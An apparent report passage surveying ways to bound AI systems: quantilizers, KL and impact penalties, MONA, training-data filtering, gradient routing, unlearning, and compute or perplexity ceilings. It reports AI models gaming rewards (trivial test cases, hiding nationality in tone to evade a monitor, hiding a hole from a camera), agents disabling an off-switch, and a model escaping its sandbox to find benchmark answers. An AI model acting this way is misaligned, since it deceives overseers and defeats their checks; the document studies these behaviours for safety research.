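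Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) suggests that a natural way to build a quantilizer today is to draw samples from a generative model, such as a language model, under suitable conditions. If scores follow a bell curve, selecting from the top 0.01% of plans instead of the top 1% raises the average score from 2.7 to 4.0 standard deviations above the mean. But it also multiplies the bound on harm by 100, and a system that draws plans and keeps the best must draw about 100 times as many. *Quantilization*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where researchers discussed much of this work, describes quantilizers as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

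### Penalties for distance from a base model

Developers of language models already use a looser version of the idea. When they train a model on human approval, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Training then maximises:

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ base model)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. Developers hope that a model close to its starting point will keep producing outputs for which the reward is a reliable guide.

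Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail completely when the errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose that under the base model the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. Training could make the model produce errors above 1,000 in one output out of every thousand. This would raise the average reward by about 1 while moving the model a distance of only about 0.013 from the base model. If the model instead produced errors above a million in one output out of every million, the reward would still rise by about 1, but the distance would fall to about 0.00003. A model can therefore get arbitrarily high reward while staying almost identical to the base model and being no more useful. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), the distance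 would stay near 1 in both cases, so the penalty would discourage these changes.

KL divergence is an average, so it rises only a little when a very rare output becomes enormously more likely. In the first case, training made the extreme outputs a million times more likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 cannot make any output more than 100 times more likely.

The penalty does work if the errors are light-tailed and independent of an output's real quality. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the programs that supply the score in this kind of training, and the rewards looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high rewards. A model that used the best string 1% of the time would move about 13 units from its base and gain only 0.026 in reward. Independence is less likely to hold, because in earlier experiments true quality fell as training raised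 the reward, which should not happen if both assumptions held. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why training on human approval has worked as well as it has.

Rewards used in future systems may be more dangerous. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent rewarded for trading profits would pose this danger. Its developer could cap the reward, but then the agent would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

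*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that when a base model has learned to imitate a trusted person, a system that stays close to the base model is not guaranteed to stay close to the person. The same caution applies to a quantilizer built on a language model, because its bound is relative to the model's behaviour, not the behaviour of the people the model imitates.

### Penalties for side effects

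An *impact penalty* lowers an agent's reward for changing the world more than its task requires. Every action changes something, so the designer needs a measure of which changes matter. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) present *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals.

The designer first picks a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty and the agent's new reward are:

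Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the reward for the task, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and Scale is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), which keeps the units comparable. Breaking a vase makes every goal that involves vases harder to achieve, so the agent loses points even if the designer never thought about vases. The agent also loses points for becoming *more* able to achieve the other goals. Preventing its own shutdown would greatly increase its ability to achieve nearly any goal, so the penalty discourages it from trying. AUP therefore acts directly on the incentive to seek power that instrumental convergence describes.

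Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid. One version of AUP looked several steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, and another learned by trial and error and compared only the next step.

| Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | AUP, looking ahead | AUP, next step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
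| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its off-switch | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back to break | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The off-switch failure comes from delayed effects. If the agent waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it immediately appears to change very little. With the test's settings, the penalty is 1 unit when it should be 250.

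The choice of comparison can also create bad incentives. When Turner and colleagues compared the world with what it would have been had the agent never acted, the agent saved the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the conveyor belt to break. When they compared the world with its starting state, the agent blocked the pallet to keep things as they were. AUP avoids both errors here by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

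The weight λ is hard to set. If it is too small, the side effects return. If it is above 1, the agent never finishes. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer achieve anything else and the penalty equals Scale. The reward for success is then 1 − λ, which is negative.

Researchers have published few tests of impact penalties or quantilizers on recent language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP's formula for such a test. A language model cannot readily compute the Qᵢ values, so they used scores from five smaller models instead, each rating possible actions on a quality such as honesty or fairness. The penalty is the total difference between an action's scores and those of a cautious default action. To avoid guessing λ, they raised it after each violation and lowered it after each step without one.

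They ran the method on text-based adventure games that reward players for lying, stealing and betrayal as well as for better conduct. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 21.5% without the penalty and 12.7% with it, while its reward stayed about the same (54.0 and 55.5). A stricter setting cut the rate to 6.2%, but the reward fell to 39.5. In a second test, on software tasks, the system also solved fewer problems under a stricter setting.

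The result shows that the arithmetic of an impact penalty can restrain a language model with moderate drawbacks. It is weaker evidence for AUP itself, because the scores measured how the smaller models rated an action, not how much power the action gave the agent. The method controls how often violations happen over a long run, so it can learn from violations only if they are survivable. Overman and Bayati accept that it is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

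### Training one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for the rewards that follow it, so training can produce long strategies that nobody understands. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A baffling strategy that wins at Go is a good one, because winning is exactly what the designers want. But when the score is an imperfect measure of what they want, people may be unable to tell whether a strategy is brilliant or just exploits a flaw in the score.

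Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training on one step at a time. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each action earns only its immediate reward plus an approval score, in which an overseer estimates how much the action helps with the rest of the task:

Ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + approval now

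The system can still learn a long plan, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. It gains nothing from setting up a later cheat, even one the overseer would not recognise, because the earlier step gets no credit for the later reward.

Researchers at Google DeepMind compared the two kinds of training in three environments, using the same feedback for both. The first two environments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each.

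In the programming environment, the model wrote test cases for a problem and then a program to pass them. The score for the tests depended on whether they were correct but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same right answer, which made them trivial to pass. It scored highly, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model scored lower but wrote better programs.

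In the loan environment, the model had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of its rewrite. It described the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's accuracy dropped sharply. With MONA, the change made no difference, and the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

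The third environment was a grid world in which an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one block to hide the hole from the camera and then pushed both blocks in. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended.

The protection disappears if approval depends on the actual outcome. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten text. The model in training soon learned to influence that copy through the tone of the text, and nationality affected the decisions again. Scientist AI's training requires consequence-invariance for a similar reason.

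MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering a user or writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Each step must therefore be small enough for the overseer to judge, which could severely restrict a very capable system. MONA also removes only the incentive for long-range scheming that training creates, so a model that has picked up the habit elsewhere could keep it.

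MONA's design reduces performance. A MONA system could still exceed human ability, because people can often recognise a good move that they would not have thought of, but it would be unlikely to learn a move like AlphaGo's move 37, which no overseer would have approved. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They advise against using it on the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems.

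### Human-level limits on speed and memory

*Artificial stupidity* is a blunter proposal, in which the developer caps a system's speed, memory and processing near human levels so that it cannot consider far more plans than a person could and its supervisors can keep up. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020) treats it as one of two broad long-term approaches to AI safety.

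A cap on speed is easy to understand and does not depend on a base distribution or an overseer's judgement. But a thousand slow copies working in parallel can do a great deal, so the cap would have to cover the whole group. A system with a small memory can get around that limit by keeping notes. Much of the commercial value of AI also comes from its speed, so developers have a strong reason to raise the speed cap. And slowing a system down does not change what it learned in training, so a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent is still dangerous if it writes no faster than a person.

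## Systems trained without dangerous knowledge or skills

A developer can also try to produce a model that lacks dangerous knowledge. Researchers have tested this design limit more directly than any other, using three methods. *Data filtering* removes text containing the knowledge before pretraining. *Gradient routing* lets the model train on that text but confines what it learns to weights that the developer can delete afterwards. *Unlearning* tries to remove the knowledge from a model that has already learned it.

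### Filtering the pretraining data

One of the largest public tests of filtering targeted biology that could help someone make a weapon. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Some trained on all the text and others on a filtered version.

The filter had two stages. The first looked for specialist terms from a list, and about 92% of documents contained too few of them to need further checks. In the second, a small language model scored the remaining documents and discarded the hazardous ones. Running this model took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word list caught, about 8% of the total.

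O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with questions about biology that is harmless in itself but tends to accompany dangerous knowledge. Someone could score 46% on the standard test by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

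Filtering matters most for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and train further. O'Brien and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their own models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, while safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think finding good text to train on may be the greater obstacle. The harmless collection they used, with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make.

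The filtered models could still use information they were given. They did well on a new set of 1,000 questions when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing each answer. Access to a search engine could therefore undo much of the benefit of filtering. A company that keeps its weights private can also use this ability to help vetted scientists, by providing a library of sensitive papers that the model can consult only for them.

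In a separate post, O'Brien says that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, and he worries that companies treat it as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but to stop working as models improve.

A similar experiment at Anthropic had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and compared models trained with and without it. Filtering lowered the score on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the 8.7 points above chance. Scores on prose, code, mathematics and ordinary science did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model knew so little about these weapons that the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect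 a leading model.

Chen and colleagues also had trouble deciding what to remove. They tried several classifiers, programs that judge whether a document is harmful. A large language model with written instructions did best on artificial examples, but running it on all the data would have taken too much computation, so they used it to double-check what a less demanding classifier had flagged. A model trained on the data filtered this way scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect this happened because real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

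Filtering is difficult partly because hazardous passages can appear in otherwise harmless documents. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore tested filtering individual tokens rather than whole documents. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, an ordinary model needed one seven-thousandth of the computation to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model did. It needed about a thirtieth to match a model trained with whole documents removed. The advantage of token filtering grew with model size, and the filtering reduced knowledge of biology only slightly.

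Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical tokens out of a model's training data made it easier to teach the model to decline medical questions, even though a model that knows no medicine might be expected to recognise them poorly. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. A model trained with whole medical documents filtered out refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

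AI companies reveal little about how they filter training data. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that they were "incredibly secretive" about this. The magazine also reported that OpenAI had described filtering the data for an open-weight model, especially to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

### Confining a subject to removable weights

Any filter makes mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, more than half of what it flagged was harmless. A laxer filter would discard fewer harmless documents but miss more hazardous ones.

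Gradient routing copes better with such mistakes. During training, a *gradient* tells the training procedure how to adjust each weight after a prediction. The developer sets aside a small group of weights for the dangerous subject and controls which weights each piece of text can change. *Selective gradient masking*, the version that Shilov and colleagues developed, works as follows:

| Training text | Weights set aside | All other weights |
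|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | Learn | Take part in the prediction but do not change |
| Labelled safe | Switched off | Learn |
| Unlabelled | Learn | Learn |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The rest of the network has already been trained to work without them, so it keeps most of its other abilities.

The method can still work when some dangerous text is unlabelled, even though that text can change every weight. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, dangerous text changes them far more than safe text does, even without a label. To measure how much knowledge still reaches the rest of the network, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, then removed the weights reserved for Spanish. They had left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The final model knew about as much Spanish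 as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have let all of it through.

They also removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. For any given level of performance on other subjects, the model knew less biology than one trained on filtered data, but training took about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance. *Gradient Routing* (2024) had earlier applied the technique to virology in a model with 700 million weights. Even after some retraining on virology, that model's error had risen nearly six times as much on weapons-related biology as on general web text.

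Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave one model four removable modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. A biosecurity laboratory could use a version with virology while the public uses one without it. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training text, and better when half the text had no labels.

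Roland and colleagues trained models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights. Deleting a module left larger models further behind ordinary models of the same size on the missing subject, but they were still better at that subject than smaller models with the same module deleted. Removing a subject therefore does not cap a model's ability in it, so a developer would have to test each larger model again.

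Deleting modules limits only the copies they are deleted from. A company that offers both versions must also keep the complete model, and anyone who stole it would have all the modules.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the work as early research that has not been applied to any Claude model and may never be. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not what the models can do. Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

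### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is attractive because the developer can apply it to an existing model instead of repeating pretraining. One widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model to produce internal activity resembling random noise on the dangerous subject while preserving its normal activity on everything else.

The main problem with unlearning is that the knowledge comes back quickly with further training. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues found that a model treated with RMU regained its biology knowledge after 50 steps, while the model made with selective gradient masking took 350. Rathi and Radford's largest RMU model needed a thirteenth as much text to relearn medicine as the model trained with medical tokens removed, and RMU's disadvantage grew with model size. Roland and colleagues tried a different unlearning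 method, MaxEnt, and further training restored nearly all the lost performance. These results suggest that unlearning mostly suppresses knowledge that is still in the weights.

O'Brien and colleagues tested *circuit breaking*, which redirects a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material. It initially worked about as well as filtering but quickly lost its effect when they trained the model on ordinary encyclopaedia text. Someone who fine-tuned such a model for a harmless purpose could accidentally remove the safeguard. The filtered models did not regain dangerous knowledge when trained on the same text.

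Circuit breaking helped where filtering had failed, because models with this safeguard could not readily use a dangerous passage even when it contained the answer. The two methods therefore complement each other. But none of the defences worked when O'Brien and colleagues both trained the models further and supplied them with such passages. They also tried teaching the models false information about the subject, but found no convincing evidence that this worked better than filtering alone.

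### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, applied this kind of limit to a leading open-weight model in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack-related material from the model's training to limit misuse. Moonshot also trained a version with that material left in and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

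| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The new training raised the score by about 57 points without the cuts and by about 48 with them. The cuts therefore prevented only 9.5 points of the gain, or about a sixth.

The most likely explanation is that most of the hacking ability came from general ability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with far more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. Much of that training would help with hacking even if no task involved an attack. Like a programmer fixing a bug, a system exploiting a flaw has to read unfamiliar code, guess where it might go wrong, test the guess, and try again if the guess is wrong.

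The scores do not prove this, because the filter may have missed some of the relevant material. The cuts probably also came too late to affect what Kimi K3 had learned in its own pretraining, so they were a weaker measure than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. A model that had never trained on text about computer security might have gained less from the same reinforcement learning.

A single benchmark can also make the effect of a cut look smaller or larger than it is. The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. The cuts did more good than a 9.5-point drop suggests if the extra failures were the hardest and most dangerous tasks, but less if real attackers mostly need the easier ones. The test also doesn't measure how quickly someone could restore the missing skill after downloading the weights.

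In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a broader test of the model on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks on which a system can attempt a long attack. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well on three new ranges as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the hardest range, but the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro was clearly still good at cyberattacks.

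### Knowledge, skills and loss of control

A fact is easiest to leave out of training data when few documents contain it and little else depends on it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering worked for specialised biology. Details of a particular laboratory procedure appear in a small share of text, and a model rarely needs them to answer questions about history or even school biology.

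Planning, persuasion and programming are different because a model can learn them from almost anything. To remove every example of planning, a developer would have to discard recipes, project schedules, detective stories and most computer programs. Persuasion appears in letters, speeches and reviews, and good tutors and doctors need it. Programming is one of the main things customers pay for. The Bounded AI zone depends on keeping some of these skills weak in an otherwise strong system, but none of the filtering experiments described here was designed to remove any of them.

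Hacking combines both kinds of ability. A developer can leave descriptions of particular attacks out of the training data, but a good programmer with enough time can find new ones. The Kimi result is consistent with this.

Misuse and loss of control depend on different abilities. In misuse, a person supplies the harmful aim and uses the system to achieve it. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon may already have the motive, the money and a plan, and lack only the expertise. A model that also lacks this expertise gives them little help. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data therefore suits this problem well, at least while the person cannot find the missing information elsewhere and give it to the model.

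Loss of control occurs when a system pursues something its developers do not want and they cannot stop it. Knowledge of weapons could make the outcome worse, but a system does not need it to escape supervision. It would need to plan over a long period, write programs, hide its actions and perhaps persuade people to help. Mateusz therefore forbids a bounded software engineer to copy itself elsewhere or improve itself, both of which rely heavily on ordinary programming skills. Skill at computer intrusion matters for both misuse and loss of control, since a criminal could use it against a bank and a system could use it to leave the machines it runs on.

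A system may not need expert hacking skills to get past a barrier. Kimi K3 solved only a third of Moonshot's hacking tasks, but Constantin notes that it drew scrutiny in August for escaping a *sandbox*, a closed test environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online.

Some knowledge relevant to loss of control might still be worth removing. Chen and colleagues suggest leaving out research papers that describe how an AI could deceive its developers, sabotage their work or cheat in training. They hope this would make a model less capable of such behaviour and less inclined to it. The first hope is more plausible because filtering can remove specific facts, such as the details of a particular monitoring system, though an agent with a search engine might find them anyway.

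The second hope has less support. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier experiments in which researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data. The models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than models trained on everything. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works poorly against inclinations because a model does not need precise knowledge to act on them. Reinforcement learning can also reward deception in a model that has never trained on a paper about deception.

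Luuk's case for restricting knowledge instead of intelligence is stronger for preventing misuse than for preventing loss of control, because making a model too weak at planning and programming to escape supervision would probably also make it worse at most useful work.

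## Ceilings on training compute and pretraining loss

A ceiling on overall capability would stop developers from making models more capable than an agreed level until they could supervise stronger ones. It would not require anyone to separate dangerous skills from useful ones. Nobody has a unit for general capability, so each proposal limits a measurable proxy. Aguirre would limit the computation used to train and run AI. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text.

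### Limits on computation

In another chapter of his essay, *How to not build AGI* (2025), Aguirre argues that the only known way to make powerful general AI is to train very large neural networks with enormous amounts of computation. Software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, but the specialised chips that do the computation are expensive and extremely hard to manufacture, and an auditor can count their operations. Aguirre compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium, which is also scarce and difficult to produce.

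A cap on training limits the total number of operations, or FLOP, that go into a model. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A cap on running a model limits how much it can do once trained. Aguirre describes chips that would perform only a licensed number of operations before the user needed new permission, and others that could not run a model above a set speed. The cap on running a model matters because a model can often do more if it works on a problem for longer or runs as many copies.

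Better algorithms erode both caps, because capability depends on how efficiently a developer uses the computation as well as on the amount:

effective computation = operations used × efficiency of the method

If efficiency doubled every year, then after five years a developer under a fixed cap of 10²⁶ FLOP could train a model that would have needed 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start. To hold capability steady, governments would have to halve the cap every year, to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after five years. Roughly 310 of the same chips could do that much work in 116 days, so inspectors would have to watch far more computing centres, including much smaller ones.

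Anthropic has given some idea of how far the erosion has gone. On 4 December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, some considerably less. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) says these included models that had advanced the state of the art. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI did more of the algorithmic research. The totals include reinforcement learning, as *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out on LessWrong.

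A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP or higher would therefore have allowed most of the year's Claude models, but it might have stopped the strongest. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more compute, and probably Opus 5.5 as well.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects caps on individual training runs to become easier to get around. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his views by 机器之心, reports that he thinks a developer doing research at full speed might in future stay among the leaders without any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies also use it for experiments and for generating training data. A cap on a company's total computation would therefore be harder to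 get around than a cap on each training run.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which developers have extra safety duties. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10²⁵ for large developers. Lawmakers can set such a threshold low because the developer of a harmless model above it only has some extra work to do. They need to be more careful with a ceiling, because one set too low would stop useful products. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals. If so, the same cap would let some companies build more capable models than others.

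### Pretraining loss as a measure

A ceiling on pretraining loss would avoid part of this problem. A better pretraining method reaches a lower loss with the same compute, so a ceiling on loss would cover improvements in method that a ceiling on compute leaves out.

The loss, also called log-perplexity, is an average over the N tokens of a text that the model has not trained on:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

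perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of 20% adds −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, to the sum, while a probability of 90% adds about 0.11.

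A log-perplexity of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of e^0.76, or about 2.14. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. The geometric mean of the probabilities it assigns to the correct tokens is 1/2.14, or about 47%.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published such values for its own models. The first three values in this table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last row is a range that OpenAI's models have not yet reached.

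| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major new mathematical results | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | about 50% |

These differences look small for such large changes in ability. An average over all tokens includes many easy ones, such as the closing bracket in a line of code, which even a weak model predicts well, so much of the remaining improvement has to come from harder tokens.

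OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the results for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects that the way OpenAI measured the loss produced the shape of the curve, partly because recent models train on more code.

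### OpenAI's proposals

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued for using loss as a shared measure. He thinks most methods in AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. If so, progress in prediction is the main source of surprising new abilities, and a single number, the loss, can track that progress whether people or AI systems did the research. Developers can also measure the loss before reinforcement learning begins, and it does not saturate as a benchmark does when models start getting every question right.

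Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and would then agree on the next one. His example of a milestone is a successor to *chain-of-thought monitors*, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. David Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) quotes the full passage, including the warning about the range from 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki does not know what the new abilities will be and says developers may not be testing for them. He also expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse and models to get better at recognising tests.

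OpenAI may be close to that range. 机器之心 gives a loss of 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model from November. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 from there in about two and a half months, whereas at the earlier rate it would have needed about a year and a half. A ceiling just above the range would therefore soon affect OpenAI itself. But Pachocki has not said where the first limit should be, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

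The right ceiling is also hard to work out. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from recent progress, and no experiment has shown that a model at 0.72 is safe.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, made the idea company policy on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their first principle is that superintelligence should be limited in how intelligent it becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Their second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

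They give a reason for limits that applies even if alignment succeeds. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their view that, even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Suppose an aligned AI recommends a change to the financial system, but nobody can follow its reasoning or foresee the consequences. The people who approve the change are then not really deciding anything. Better alignment would not help them, but limiting the gap between the AI and its overseers might. On this argument, developers need design limits as well as alignment, even after alignment works.

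Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They do say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, reads Altman and Brockman's proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That reading is fair as long as the proposal contains no number or test. A demanding test with a date for the first limit would change this, because a company that failed the test would have to stop.

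The proposed measure, perplexity, also doesn't suit the first principle. Altman and Brockman want a limit relative to people, but developers can use perplexity only to compare models with each other. They would need other tests to measure how far a model with a given loss exceeds a person at, say, law or computer security.

### Different abilities at the same loss

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss figures and agreed that developers need shared measures, particularly to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. But he thinks loss works better as a research tool than as a basis for limits.

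His main evidence is a comparison of the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A ceiling at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was clearly more capable. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. (Anthropic measures loss on different data and in different units, so its values are not comparable with OpenAI's.)

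The gains came mostly from reinforcement learning, which taught o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. OpenAI says that such reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A model with a low loss will probably be good at many things, but one with a higher loss may be just as good after further training, so a limit on pretraining loss may not limit capabilities.

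Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is more favourable in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). He considers loss a good candidate for one measure among several and wants every leading company to publish it, but says it leaves out at least half the picture. He reads OpenAI's graph as showing that pretraining changed little in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training. A ceiling just below GPT-4's loss would have held back very little in those years. It would have mattered much more in 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining began to improve quickly again.

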